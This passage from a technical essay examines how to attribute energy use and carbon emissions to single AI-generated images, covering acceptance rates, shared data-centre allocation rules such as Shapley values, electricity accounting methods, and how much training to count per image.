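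Part of the increase per request may come from people who visited the site and left without making a request. Devices and networks account for 45% of the 463 tonnes, or about 2.8 g per visit. If these visitors used their devices and the networks as much as the others did, they account for about 2.8 g of the 12.3 g per request. It makes sense to include them in the footprint of a year of service, since the host's site attracted them. But someone who wants to know the footprint of submitting one prompt would probably leave them out, which lowers the figure to about 9.6 g.

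The 2024 paper also reports that "one inference" used 1.38 Wh, without stating whether an inference produces one picture or all four. At 410 g per kilowatt-hour, that corresponds to 0.57 g. If it covered four pictures, the electricity for generating them would account for only 7% of the 7.84 g, yet the paper reports that inference dominates the carbon footprint. If it covered one picture, four would cause 2.3 g, or 29%, before adding cooling and manufacturing the server. This is still low for a dominant share, but it fits the paper's claim much better.

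Some evidence supports the other reading. The paper describes a single use of the service as one inference, and each use returns four pictures. Iyengar and colleagues also measured less than 1.38 Wh per picture for Stable Diffusion 2, a closely related model. At 512×512 pixels, with 50 steps and guidance, a picture took 0.10 Wh with 16-bit numbers and 0.30 Wh with 32-bit numbers, so four 32-bit pictures would take 1.2 Wh. But those measurements cover one graphics processor and exclude idle power, while Berthelot and colleagues' meter would also have picked up the rest of the server.

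The measurement seems more likely to refer to one picture, but the evidence is too weak to rely on that reading. Anyone who quotes the measurement per picture has to choose between 1.38 Wh and 0.35 Wh.

### Counting rejected attempts

The last row of the table assumes that a user keeps one picture from every request. Often it takes several requests to get a picture worth keeping. If a user accepts each generated picture with probability p, and each attempt is independent of the others, it takes 1/p attempts on average to get an accepted one:

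energy per accepted image = energy per generated image ÷ p

Suppose model A uses 0.5 Wh per generated image and users accept one image in ten, while model B uses 1 Wh and users accept one in four. Model A then uses 5 Wh per accepted image, and model B uses 4 Wh. A model that uses twice as much energy per generated image as another uses less per accepted image if users accept its images more than twice as often.

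Generating several images per request can cancel this advantage. Suppose both models return four images at a time, and the user stops at the first set that contains an acceptable one. The chance that a set contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, or 34% for model A and 68% for model B. A set uses 2 Wh with A and 4 Wh with B, so an accepted image takes about 5.8 Wh with A and 5.9 Wh with B. The advantage disappears because model B more often produces more than one acceptable image when the user needs only one.

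Paludan and colleagues tested how such sets affect users. They asked 24 design students to create story characters using four versions of an image generator, with about five minutes for each task. The versions returned either one picture or four, and either finished each picture or paused after 20 of its 30 denoising steps so that the user could decide whether to continue.

Returning four pictures used about 1.8 Wh more per task than returning one, or about the energy of six finished pictures. The students' ratings of how well the tool supported their creativity didn't differ significantly, though 20 of the 24 said in interviews that they preferred getting four. Pausing early saved about 0.84 Wh per task. A rejected attempt can therefore use less energy than a finished picture, so multiplying the number of attempts by the energy of a finished picture may overestimate the total.

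The study doesn't give an acceptance rate, and many of the students ran out of time. Longer sessions suggest the rate can be very low. Paludan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which architecture students used image generators to design a cultural centre, producing a floor plan, an interior and a façade. In about 80 minutes they entered an average of 39.2 prompts, or about 13 per view. If every prompt returned four pictures and the student kept one per view, each accepted picture would account for the energy used to generate about 52.

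Professional video production shows similar numbers. In Carbon Trust's case study, a studio generated 2,137 clips for a 53-second scene. It enlarged 87 of them to full resolution, at about three per shot, which implies about 29 shots and about 74 generated clips per shot. Some of those clips were intermediate stages rather than failures. Carbon Trust also cites a one-minute Coca-Cola advertisement whose creators reported using 70,000 generated clips.

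The accepted image is the closest of the four units to what users want, but it is hard to define. A provider could count downloads, but people also download pictures to compare them, and some take a screenshot instead. Others give up without accepting anything, and the energy they used still has to be allocated. The acceptance rate also depends on more than the model. An experienced user may need fewer attempts, and Carbon Trust notes that some production contracts require a minimum number of iterations. A better model wouldn't reduce the number of attempts under those contracts unless the terms changed.

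### Which unit suits which purpose

The best starting point for comparing models is a generated image of stated size and minimum quality, because a laboratory can repeat the measurement. If the models differ greatly in how often they produce a usable picture, the comparison also needs acceptance rates from the same users doing the same tasks. Without those rates, a buyer could choose model A in the example and use more energy.

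A user needs a figure per request, since they usually choose whether to submit a prompt, not how many pictures come back. The figure should include everything the request sets off, such as the web search and planning that some of OpenAI's image tools now do before drawing. But requests vary too much for one average to be useful. Paludan and colleagues describe a Midjourney feature that turns one prompt with three colours and two settings into six prompts, returning 24 pictures.

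A year of service is the natural unit for a company's accounts, because it includes rejected pictures, idle visitors and all other activity. It also makes the adding-up test easy to apply. But the yearly total alone is a poor measure of efficiency, because it can rise when the service becomes more popular or when each picture takes more energy.

An operator could let readers calculate emissions in any of the four units by publishing its total yearly emissions and the number of requests, pictures at each size, and downloads. Readers would then not need the assumptions about visits and requests that the Stable Diffusion assessments had to make.

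## Sharing data-centre electricity and hardware among images

An image service usually shares its servers, cooling and buildings with other work, so its yearly emissions total already depends on how the shared emissions were divided. ISO 14044 calls this division allocation and ranks the ways to handle it. The practitioner should first try to avoid allocation, either by splitting the process into parts that each serve one product or by expanding the system to cover all the products together. If neither works, the practitioner should divide the emissions according to their physical relations with the products, and use other relations, such as price, only as a last resort.

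The work of a data centre can often be split into parts whose electricity use is measured separately. If some servers only make images and others only answer text questions, a meter on each group measures the electricity used for each task. Metering can't separate two users' images when the same processor handles both at once.

Expanding the system is less helpful here. Suppose one server makes images and answers text questions, using 100 kWh a day, while separate servers would use 80 kWh for the images and 30 kWh for the text. An assessor can avoid dividing the electricity by reporting 100 kWh for the day's images and text together, but this gives no figure for a single image. The usual workaround is to subtract the 30 kWh that the text would have used on a separate server, which leaves 70 kWh for the images. The same method leaves 20 kWh for the text, so the two figures add up to 90 kWh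 and the remaining 10 kWh is assigned to neither.

The remaining option is to allocate emissions by a physical quantity. The standard requires one that reflects how emissions change when the amount of product changes, which rules out, for example, the size of the image file. For diffusion models, the number of arithmetic operations is a good candidate, since Iyengar and colleagues found that energy use is almost proportional to it. Allocating by operations gives quite different results from dividing equally among images. A server that makes one of their 1024×1024 Qwen-Image pictures (3.58 Wh) and one at 512×512 (1.12 Wh) uses 4.70 Wh. Equal division assigns 2.35 Wh to each image, about twice what the smaller one needs.

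Allocating emissions by price is easy, but it works badly for images. It would assign more emissions to a picture made on an expensive plan than to the same picture made on a cheap plan, and none to a picture made on a free plan.

### Images in the same batch

A server can generate several images together as a batch. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* divides the batch's energy equally among its images. This is reasonable when the images have the same size and number of steps, because any rule that treats such images alike would also divide the energy equally.

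Energy use per image still differs between batches, since an image generated alone when demand is low may use more energy than one generated alongside others. According to *Where Do the Joules Go?*, larger batches can cut the energy per token of text models by a factor of three to five. Diffusion models probably gain less, partly because each image takes so long that a service can't generate many at once without keeping users waiting.

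Dividing a batch's energy among requests is harder for text models, and may be harder for image generators that also build their output piece by piece, because requests of very different lengths join and leave the batch while others are still running. A common way to divide the energy is by tokens, counting both those the model reads and those it generates.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JouleShare*, tested this rule on text. They ran every possible combination of requests in groups of eight, 255 combinations per group, and recorded the graphics processor's power. Running all eight requests together used 1,989 joules on average, compared with 8,532 joules when they ran one at a time. They used the measurements to calculate each request's Shapley value, which is its share of the energy under a method explained in the next part. Measured against the Shapley values, division by tokens assigned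 about 22% of the batch's energy to the wrong requests.

The group with the largest error shows why. These are three of its eight requests:

| Tokens read | Tokens generated | Share by tokens | Share by energy when run alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,254 | 377 | 2,528 J | 706 J | 975 J |
| 39 | 376 | 122 J | 662 J | 533 J |
| 36 | 38 | 22 J | 65 J | 30 J |

The first two requests generated answers of almost the same length. Dividing the energy by tokens assigns the first request 21 times as much as the second, but their Shapley values differ by a factor of less than two. A model reads the tokens of a prompt in parallel but generates its answer one token at a time, so reading a token takes much less energy than generating one. The same may be true of image generators of this kind, though Luo and colleagues measured only text. If it is, dividing by tokens would assign too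 little energy to a short prompt that produces a large picture, compared with a text request that has a long document attached.

*GreenPassport* (Lu, 2026), a proposed carbon record for AI requests that cross borders, treats the two kinds of token separately. Its default rule divides energy among requests according to their reading time, their generating time and the memory they occupy, with declared weights for the last two. Lu allows other rules, including marginal and Shapley division, but requires the record to name the rule used, because different rules can give different values for the same measurements. Lu also warns that division by tokens can assign too much energy to requests with long answers. The measurements by Luo and colleagues mostly suggest the opposite, at least for batches that mix long prompts with short ones.

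### The Shapley value

The server used 100 kWh to make images and text together, compared with 80 kWh for images alone and 30 kWh for text alone. If the images are counted first, they account for 80 kWh and the text adds 20 kWh. If the text is counted first, it accounts for 30 kWh and the images add 70 kWh. The Shapley value is each one's average share over all possible orders, which is 75 kWh for the images and 25 kWh for the text, adding up to the full 100 kWh.

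The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in the early 1950s for dividing the gains of a group among its members. Han, Kakadia and colleagues (2025), in *Fair-CO2*, apply it to cloud computing and list four properties that recommend it:

- A job that adds nothing to emissions gets no share.
- Two jobs with the same effect get the same share.
- The shares add up to the total.
- An assessor can divide the emissions of each rack separately and add up the results.

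No other rule has all four.

A batch of three images shows how the rules differ. Suppose a server can mix sizes, and that every batch takes 3 Wh regardless of its contents, because the processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. A poster adds 4 Wh and each of two thumbnails adds 1 Wh, for a total of 9 Wh. (For most diffusion models the fixed part would be smaller than this.)

| Rule | Poster | First thumbnail | Second thumbnail | Sum |
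|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3 Wh | 3 Wh | 3 Wh | 9 Wh |
| In proportion to operations | 6 Wh | 1.5 Wh | 1.5 Wh | 9 Wh |
| Marginal: what leaving the image out would save | 4 Wh | 1 Wh | 1 Wh | 6 Wh |
| Shapley value | 5 Wh | 2 Wh | 2 Wh | 9 Wh |

The poster's Shapley value is the energy it adds to the batch, averaged over the six orders in which the three images could join. In the two orders where the poster comes first, it adds 7 Wh, made up of its own 4 Wh and the fixed 3 Wh. In the other four, it adds only its own 4 Wh. The average is (2 × 7 + 4 × 4) ÷ 6, or 5 Wh.

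The marginal rule is the right one for a user deciding whether to leave an image out, but it leaves a third of the energy unassigned. Under the other three rules, the shares add up to the total. Equal shares don't account for the poster's size and give it less than the 4 Wh that it adds by itself. Dividing by operations and the Shapley value differ only over the fixed 3 Wh, and measurement can't settle which is right. The Shapley value splits the 3 Wh equally, on the ground that any of the images would have caused it alone. Dividing by operations assigns most of it to the poster, on the ground that the poster accounts for most of the use.

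The Shapley value also depends on whether images or requests count as participants. If one user ordered both thumbnails in a single request, counting requests gives two participants instead of three. The share of the other user's poster then rises to 5.5 Wh, and the thumbnails' combined share falls from 4 Wh to 3.5 Wh.

Han and colleagues and Luo and colleagues go too far in describing the Shapley value as the ground truth against which to judge simpler rules. Luo and colleagues measured the energy of each combination, which is a large advance on arguing from principle. But the Shapley value averages over orders of arrival that never happened, and the case for taking that average rests on the four properties, which are about fairness. The result also depends on the circumstances. When the eight requests in the table above arrived half a second apart instead of together, the Shapley value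 of the smallest rose from 30 to 146 joules.

Another objection used to be that the number of combinations to measure doubles with every additional request. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by training a simple statistical model on their measurements. The model estimates the Shapley shares from token counts alone, assigning about 6% of the energy to the wrong requests when requests start together and about 9% when they arrive at intervals. An operator could train a similar model for images by measuring a few hundred combinations once.

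### Idle machines

The best public figures on idle capacity come from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded the power of the machines serving the company's Gemini assistant in May 2025. They put the median text prompt at 0.24 Wh:

| Part | Energy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
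| Main processors and memory of the same machines | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

A narrower measurement, covering only the AI processors in Google's most efficient data centres, gave 0.10 Wh. The boundary and the choice of sites changed the result by a factor of 2.4. The absolute figures are old, as Google had cut the energy per prompt 33-fold in the preceding year, and they do not include image generation. But the proportions are still a useful guide to how much is in dispute.

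Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. They preferred this median to the mean because a small number of prompts use a great deal of energy. The median sensibly describes a typical prompt, but it can't serve as each prompt's share of Google's total, because multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give that total.

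Elsworth and colleagues assign a service's idle machines to the prompts it handles. Luo and colleagues instead subtract idle power before dividing the rest among requests, because the processor draws it whichever requests are running. Lu's default rule also subtracts it. *FaasMeter* (2024), a tool for measuring the energy of small programs that cloud providers run on request, includes idle power and splits it evenly among the programs. The justification is the Shapley value, which Luo and colleagues also use, but only after subtracting idle power.

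Subtracting idle power also removes more than the 10% in the table, which counts only idle machines, because busy machines have a baseline draw too. Han and colleagues cite a finding that such fixed consumption makes up about 60% of server energy in Google's data centres, though this covers ordinary servers as well as AI servers. If a processor's baseline is 30% of its full power, subtracting it lowers the figure for an image by 30% even when the processor is never idle.

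For an attributional figure, all the idle energy must be assigned, or the shares won't add up to the total. The operator keeps spare machines so that users don't have to wait, so the obvious choice is to assign the idle energy to the users of that service. An even split among programs is harder to defend, because a program that made ten images would be assigned as much as one that made a million. For a consequential figure, leaving idle energy out is correct as long as one more image doesn't lead the operator to keep another machine ready. *Measure Once, Model Everywhere* (Hoffmann and Majuntke, 2026), which estimates emissions for single web requests, treats subtracting idle energy as an accounting choice that the publisher must disclose.

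### Cooling

Emissions from cooling are the least controversial of the shared emissions. Nearly all the electricity a server draws turns into heat, so the need for cooling rises with consumption, and multiplying that consumption by the PUE reflects this physical relation. The 8% comes from Google's average PUE of 1.09.

The PUE multiplier is an average. A data centre needs more cooling on a hot afternoon than on a winter night, and some of the overhead, such as lighting, hardly depends on the servers. Hourly readings would make the estimate more accurate. The improvement would be small at a PUE of 1.09, where overhead is a twelfth of the electricity, and larger at 1.5, where it is a third.

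### Chips, servers and buildings

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* gives a simple formula for embodied emissions:

share of a job = total embodied emissions × (time reserved ÷ expected lifespan) × (resources reserved ÷ total resources)

In the specification's example, manufacturing a device emits 1,000 kg of CO2e, and the device lasts four years and is used for one job for an hour. Four years contain 35,040 hours, so that hour's share of the manufacturing emissions is about 28.5 g. If the device has eight graphics processors and an image service reserves two of them, the service's share is 7.1 g. That is 0.014 g per image if the service generates 500 images in the hour, or 0.14 g if it generates 50.

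The formula counts reserved capacity whether or not anyone uses it, which gives the service a reason not to reserve more than it needs. But the formula doesn't cover hours that nobody reserves. If customers reserve the machine for 60% of its life, the formula assigns 600 kg of the 1,000 kg and leaves 400 kg unassigned, unless the calculation includes idle machines in the system boundary, as the specification allows. Dividing the whole 1,000 kg by the reserved hours instead raises each reserved hour's share from 28.5 g to 47.6 g.

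Utilisation and lifespan are therefore the assumptions that matter most. Without the operator's logs, an outside assessment such as the one of Stable Diffusion has to rely on an assumption about how busy the machines were. Hardware emissions per image are inversely proportional to utilisation, so an image's share is four times as large on a server that is busy a quarter of the time as on one that is always busy. Assuming a lifespan of six years instead of four lowers each hour's share of the hardware emissions from 28.5 g to 19 g. Even operators, who know their utilisation, don't know a machine's lifespan until it is retired.

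Hoffmann and Majuntke use a shorter formula that multiplies the machine's hourly emissions rate by the request's processing time. This works when the machine processes requests one at a time. But if it processes four images together in a 12-second batch, the formula assigns the full 12 seconds to each image and counts the machine's embodied emissions for that time four times. The assessor first has to divide the processing time by the number of images in the batch.

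The choice of resource for dividing emissions can matter as much as the choice of time. *EcoServe* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that graphics processors cause most of the operational emissions of AI servers, while the main processors, memory and storage cause most of the embodied emissions. In the ordinary server that Han and colleagues studied, making the memory emitted 147 kg and making the main processors emitted 10 kg, although the processors draw several times as much power. Electricity use is therefore a poor basis for dividing embodied emissions.

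Suppose a server accounts for 1,000 kg of carbon emissions, 400 kg from its graphics processors and 600 kg from everything else. An image service uses one of the eight graphics processors and half the memory. Its share is 125 kg if the total is divided by graphics processors, and 500 kg if it is divided by memory. Dividing the graphics processors' emissions by processor and the rest by memory gives 50 kg plus 300 kg, or 350 kg. This last method would also fit ISO 14044 best, since it splits the process before dividing anything, though it still requires choosing an allocation key for "everything else", which here is memory.

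Han and colleagues object that all of these methods ignore the time of day. Operators buy enough servers for the busiest hour, so jobs at that hour cause purchases that jobs at night don't. Suppose a service needs ten servers by day and four by night. Counting the day first assigns it all ten servers and the night none. Counting the night first assigns it four servers and the day the other six. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of eight for the day and two for the night. Han and colleagues set the rate for an hour of server use in proportion to these values, so an image made by day is assigned four times the hardware emissions of the same image made at night.

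In 10,000 simulated schedules, the usual method of dividing by reserved resources over time differed from the Shapley value by about 80% on average. The paper's own shortcut, which compares periods instead of single jobs, differed by about 19%. The simulations used at most 22 jobs with invented schedules, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about any real image service. The argument about causes is stronger. It gives users a reason to move non-urgent work to quiet hours, which the SCI formula does not. That argument would be weaker for an operator that is short of processors and fills the quiet hours with training anyway.

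Emissions from constructing the building also have to be divided using an allocation key, usually floor space or power. The choice of key hardly matters, since the building added only about half a percent in Carbon Trust's Virginia example and would add about one percent if its assumed life were 30 years instead of 60.

### From a cloud provider's total to a customer's image

Many companies that offer image generation rent their servers, so they depend on the provider to work out their share of emissions before they can attribute any to single images. Amazon's cloud business assigns the emissions of a cluster of data centres to the racks of servers inside, then to the services that run on those racks, and then to customers' accounts. The customer has to divide the account's emissions among images.

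Working in steps fits the order in ISO 14044, because each step separates whatever it can before the next one divides the rest. But each step uses its own allocation key, and the customer sees only the result. Suppose a rack is assigned 2 tonnes of emissions for the month, and a customer who rents 30% of it is assigned 0.6 tonnes. If the customer generates a million images, each is assigned 0.6 g. If demand halves and the customer keeps the same capacity, each is assigned 1.2 g, though it takes the same computing as before. Han and colleagues note that the large providers' tools report only monthly totals, so a customer can't tell from them whether a rise came from busier servers, dirtier electricity or a change in somebody else's use of the rack.

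### Local grids and purchased certificates

The rules so far divide kilowatt-hours. Converting these to emissions requires a carbon intensity, which the GHG Protocol has two methods for calculating. The location-based method uses the average intensity of the grid where the data centre is. The market-based method uses the intensity of the electricity the company has contracted for, often by buying certificates that each represent one megawatt-hour from a clean source.

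For 2024, Elsworth and colleagues give the carbon intensity of Google's electricity as 345 g per kilowatt-hour by the location-based method and 94 g by the market-based method. The 0.24 Wh prompt therefore causes 0.083 g of location-based emissions or 0.023 g of market-based emissions. Google published the market-based figure, plus 0.010 g for hardware, for a total of 0.03 g. The location-based total would have been about 0.09 g. Electricity for the large Qwen-Image picture, at 3.58 Wh, would cause 1.24 g by the location-based method or 0.34 g by the market-based method.

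Hardware makes up about 30% of the prompt's emissions under the market-based method and about 11% under the location-based method, so the choice of method also affects how worthwhile it appears to reduce hardware emissions.

Emissions can go unreported when some of a grid's customers count certificates and others use the grid average. Suppose a grid gets 50 MWh from dams and 50 MWh from gas plants that emit 400 g per kilowatt-hour, for a total of 20 tonnes. An image company uses 50 MWh, buys certificates for all the hydropower and reports zero emissions. Its neighbours use the other 50 MWh and report the grid average of 200 g per kilowatt-hour, or 10 tonnes. Half the emissions are missing because both sides counted the hydropower. The neighbours should instead use the residual mix, which is the average for the electricity left after removing what others have claimed. They would then report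 400 g per kilowatt-hour, or the full 20 tonnes.

Even with correct bookkeeping, it is doubtful whether certificates reflect the emissions caused by making an image. If the dams would have run anyway, buying their certificates does not reduce emissions. The Green Software Foundation therefore excludes certificates from its score and accepts only grid intensities. The argument for the market-based method is that a company that pays for a new wind farm adds clean electricity to the grid but gets almost no credit for it under the location-based method.

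Under the location-based method, emissions also depend heavily on where a request is served. Lu estimates that one text request emits 0.166 g when served from Google's South Carolina region and 0.023 g when served from Oregon, a sevenfold difference that comes almost entirely from the grid. A company-wide average like Google's hides this difference by assigning some of one region's emissions to images made in another.

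The GHG Protocol is revising its Scope 2 rules for purchased electricity, and as of October 2025 it planned to publish the final standard in 2027. The draft it opened for public comment that month keeps both the location-based and market-based methods. For the market-based method, it would require certificates from the same hour as the consumption and from a grid that could have delivered the power. A company that covers its night-time image generation with solar certificates could then no longer report zero market-based emissions for it. The gap between the two methods would probably narrow, but it wouldn't close.

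### What better metering would settle

Suppose an image uses 1 Wh in the active servers, and Google's proportions for idle machines, cooling and hardware apply. Those proportions come from text generation, so the results only indicate how much each disputed choice changes the estimate.

| Choice | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity: market-based or location-based | 0.11 g | 0.41 g |
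| Baseline power and idle machines: leave out or include | 0.26 g | 0.41 g |
| Idle machines only: leave out or include | 0.38 g | 0.41 g |
| Hardware: utilisation as at Google or half of it | 0.05 g | 0.10 g |

(The second row assumes a baseline of 30% of full power. The second and third rows use the location-based intensity, and only the last row concerns embodied emissions.)

Metering would provide the figure for the last row, since operators can record utilisation. It would also measure cooling, the energy each batch uses and the number of idle machines. Outside assessors most often have to guess these quantities, so disclosing them would remove much of the spread between published figures.

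Whether a per-image figure should include a share of the emissions from idle machines depends largely on the figure's purpose. An attributional figure has to include them, while a marginal one usually doesn't. The purpose doesn't settle how to divide a batch's fixed energy among its images, though this matters little for diffusion models. Nor does it settle whether evening users should be assigned the emissions from servers bought to meet evening demand.

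The widest gap in the table is also the one that better metering would narrow least. Google's two figures differ by a factor of 3.7 even though the company knows its consumption and contracts in detail. Anyone comparing two image services should first check that both use the same method for electricity. If they don't, the difference between them may come entirely from the certificates.

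## Deciding which training belongs to an image

The worked example near the start counted a single training run, the 33,900 kWh that produced version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. But that run continued from an earlier version of the model, and somebody had to assemble the training pictures first. Before dividing training emissions among images, an assessor has to decide how much of this work to include. The candidates are:

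- the final run, which sets the parameters of the model people use
- earlier versions that the final run started from
- failed runs, and experiments to find a good design and settings
- preparation of the training data, including any captions or pictures that another model generated
- components that someone else trained, such as the text encoder that reads the prompt
- retraining after release

One possible test is to count any work without which the image could not exist. This includes most of the list, but also much work that isn't on it, such as training the older models from which researchers learned how to build image generators. The test excludes a few things but doesn't establish where to stop counting.

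### The earlier versions of Stable Diffusion

Berthelot and colleagues counted the training of versions 1.4 and 1.5. Training version 1.4 took 12,800 kWh. In an alternative scenario, they also counted versions 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which the developers had needed to produce 1.4 and 1.5. They left out version 1.3 because neither 1.4 nor 1.5 depended on it. They wrote that adding the earlier versions severely affects the climate result even for a full year of service, but they showed the effect relative to an average person's impact, not in tonnes.

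A rough figure in tonnes is still possible. *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services* puts version 1.1 at 15,000 kWh. That version had nearly three quarters as many training steps as version 1.5, but more than half of them used small pictures, which take less than a third of the electricity per step. Neither study gives the electricity for versions 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3, so the table assumes that each took as much as version 1.5, the largest of the known runs. It uses the worked example's PUE of 1.2 and 410 g per kilowatt-hour, and divides the result by the year's 150 million pictures.

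| Training counted | Electricity | Emissions | Per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.5 only | 33,900 kWh | 16.7 tonnes | 0.11 g |
| Versions 1.4 and 1.5 | 46,700 kWh | 23.0 tonnes | 0.15 g |
| Also version 1.1 | 61,700 kWh | 30.4 tonnes | 0.20 g |
| Also versions 1.0 and 1.2 (assumed) | 129,500 kWh | 63.7 tonnes | 0.42 g |
| Also version 1.3 (assumed) | 163,400 kWh | 80.4 tonnes | 0.54 g |

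The choice of versions can change an image's training share almost fivefold, but it has a smaller effect on the whole service. Adding versions 1.0 to 1.2 raises the yearly total of 360 tonnes by about 41 tonnes, or 11%. To raise it by a quarter, versions 1.0 and 1.2 would have had to use about 168,000 kWh together, five times as much as version 1.5. The table leaves out the manufacture of the training servers, but the study's results changed little with server utilisation above 20%, which suggests that manufacturing emissions are small.

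The later article counts the training of every version, and its yearly total is 463 tonnes, 103 tonnes more than the earlier total. Version 1.1 accounts for about 7 tonnes of the rise. Including the assumed figures for the other three versions brings the extra training to 57 tonnes. The extra training therefore probably explains between 7% and 56% of the rise. The article also added data storage but calls its impact negligible, so new data on visitors, or on their devices and networks, seem more likely to explain the rest.

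Whether to count version 1.3 depends on the rule used. *Estimer et comprendre les impacts environnementaux d'un service d'IA générative*, a talk by Berthelot, Caron and colleagues (2024) about the same study, included it among the versions needed to obtain 1.4 and 1.5, whereas the paper left it out. If only a model's direct ancestors count, the paper is right. An advantage of this rule is that anyone can check it against the developers' description of which version started from which. But the authors knew of no large service that used version 1.3, so this rule assigns its emissions to no image. Including version 1.3 makes the sum complete, but it also treats a side branch as part of the product.

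### Failed runs and experiments

Version 1.3 was a finished model, but developers also train small trial versions, search for good settings, and run ablation studies, in which they remove one component to see what it contributed. Sometimes they train a whole model and never release it. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites an analysis of company filings by the research group Epoch AI, which found that final training runs account for a minority of AI developers' spending on computing for research and development. If emissions are roughly proportional to spending, a figure that covers only final runs omits more than half of the emissions from developing models.

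*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimates the training emissions of 5,227 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The estimates include extra time for restarts, debugging and warming up, but exclude repeated experiments and searches for settings because developers seldom disclose them.

There is also a better reason to count crashed runs but not experiments. When a training run crashes and starts again, the emissions from the crashed run belong to the finished model, just as the emissions from cloth that a mill spoils belong to the good cloth. An experiment that compares two designs produces knowledge that the developer may use in several models or in none, so its emissions do not clearly belong to any one model.

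Suppose a developer releases three image models in a year. Their final runs emit 1,000 tonnes each, and the year's experiments emit 3,000 tonnes. Dividing the experiments' emissions equally among the models doubles each model's training emissions to 2,000 tonnes. However, half of the experiments may have informed next year's models instead. If the developer does the same amount of research every year, each model's share stays the same, because half of last year's experiments informed this year's models. If research has doubled since last year, this year's models should be assigned 750 tonnes from last year's experiments and 1,500 from this year's. The total is 2,250 tonnes, so each model's share is 750 tonnes instead of 1,000.

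Few developers could say which experiments informed which model, and two assessors with the same records would probably divide the experiments differently. The white paper recommends reporting training emissions separately from the emissions of running the model until there is a standard practice. This makes particular sense for experiments, because the developer can add up their emissions from meter readings without assigning them to individual images.

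### Base models and the models derived from them

One organisation produces a text encoder, a collection of captioned pictures or a base model, and many others may build on it. For example, Stable Diffusion's training data came from non-profit organisations, and anyone could download the model and train it further.

Suppose training a base model emits 100 tonnes, and the developer's own service makes 500 million images with it. Other people produce 1,000 derived models. Training each one emits another 10 kg, and each makes 500,000 images. In total, training emits 110 tonnes and the models make a billion images. The table shows the training emissions per image under four rules for allocating the base model's 100 tonnes.

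| Rule | Developer's images | Images from derived models | Sum of all shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model carries all of it | 0.2 g | 200 g | 100,110 tonnes |
| The first derived model carries all of it | 0 g | 200 g from the first, 0.02 g from the rest | 110 tonnes |
| Each image carries an equal part | 0.1 g | 0.12 g | 110 tonnes |
| Derived models carry none of it | 0.2 g | 0.02 g | 110 tonnes |

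Under the first rule, the shares add up to about 900 times the actual emissions. The mistake is easy to miss because each assessment looks thorough on its own. Someone assessing one derived model traces it back to the base model and includes that model's emissions, without seeing that 999 other people have done the same.

Assigning all of the base model's training emissions to the first model derived from it counts them exactly once. But those emissions were the same whichever derived model came first, and the rule rewards developers for waiting until someone else has derived one.

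Division by use passes most of the tests of a fair figure, but it needs a total count of images, which no one has because people can run open models on their own computers without reporting their use. If the makers of a tenth of the images publish no figures, 10 of the 100 tonnes appear in no one's accounts. If the developer doesn't know about those images and divides by 900 million instead of 1 billion, the published shares add up to 100 tonnes, but each is 11% too high.

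The fourth rule is the easiest to apply, and it works as long as the base model's developer runs its own service. If the developer only publishes the model, the 100 tonnes can't be assigned to any images, and the derived models' shares add up to only 10 of the 110 tonnes.

Wang and colleagues estimate that training all the models they studied emitted about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000. Fine-tuned models, which are made by training an existing model further, account for about 4,000 tonnes of this. They average 8 tonnes each, which implies that there are about 500 of them. They emitted about 60% more per unit of computation than the others, which Wang and colleagues attribute to smaller and less efficient computing facilities. Most of the emissions still come from models trained from scratch, so the treatment of base models matters more than the fine-tuning itself.

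If the figure for each of the 500 fine-tuned models also included the full emissions of an average base model, 12 tonnes, the total would rise by 6,000 tonnes. But people tend to build on large, popular models. Meta disclosed 291 tonnes for the 70-billion-parameter version of its text model Llama 2. If each fine-tuned model had a base with emissions that high, the double counting would add about 145,000 tonnes, more than twice the total for all 5,227 models.

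Wang and colleagues avoid most double counting by entering each training run once. They dropped mirror copies and copies that only store the parameters at lower precision, since making these involves no new training. Some overlap may remain, because their comparison of estimates with disclosures lists the same disclosed figure, 11.25 tonnes, for both Stable Diffusion 1 and version 1.5. If that figure covers the training of the whole family, adding both entries counts it twice. The other figures are also rough. Only 292 of the 5,227 models had usable disclosures, and about three quarters of the estimates for these models fell within a factor of two of the disclosed figures, after the most extreme errors were excluded. The estimates are accurate enough to compare 4,000 tonnes with 56,000, but not to assign grams to the images of one model.

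#### Distilled models

A derived model may contain none of the base model's parameters. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to copy the outputs of a larger "teacher". Developers also use distillation to make image models that need only a few denoising steps.

The white paper proposes attributing to the student model the emissions from generating the teacher model's outputs, but none from training the teacher. This follows assessments of recycled aluminium, which count the energy used to reprocess the metal but attribute the original smelting to the first product. It also counts the resulting incentive to distil as a benefit, since the student takes less computation to train.

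Suppose training the teacher emits 1,000 tonnes, generating its outputs emits 20 tonnes and training the student emits 30 tonnes. The rule assigns the student 50 tonnes. This works if the teacher has its own users, because the 1,000 tonnes can be attributed to their images. But a developer may train a teacher only to distil from it, whereas scrap aluminium comes from products that people wanted for their own sake. If the teacher never serves a customer, the rule leaves 1,000 of the 1,050 tonnes unattributed. Such a teacher is more like version 1.2 of Stable Diffusion than scrap aluminium, and its training emissions should count in full towards the student.

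#### Retraining for particular users

Training can also continue after release. In their talk, Berthelot and colleagues distinguished several layers of training, from the large model and its versions down to extra training for one company, one user or one session. Their assessment covered only the top layers, and they called this its main limitation.

The lower layers are easier to attribute because each serves fewer images. If a furniture company has a model retrained on its catalogue, the retraining emissions belong only to that company's images. These emissions can be large per image. Retraining that emits 10 kg adds 1 g to each of 10,000 catalogue images, more than twice the 0.41 g from electricity in the worked example. Averaging across the whole service would hide this by spreading the 10 kg over all customers' images.

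### Models trained jointly on text, images and audio

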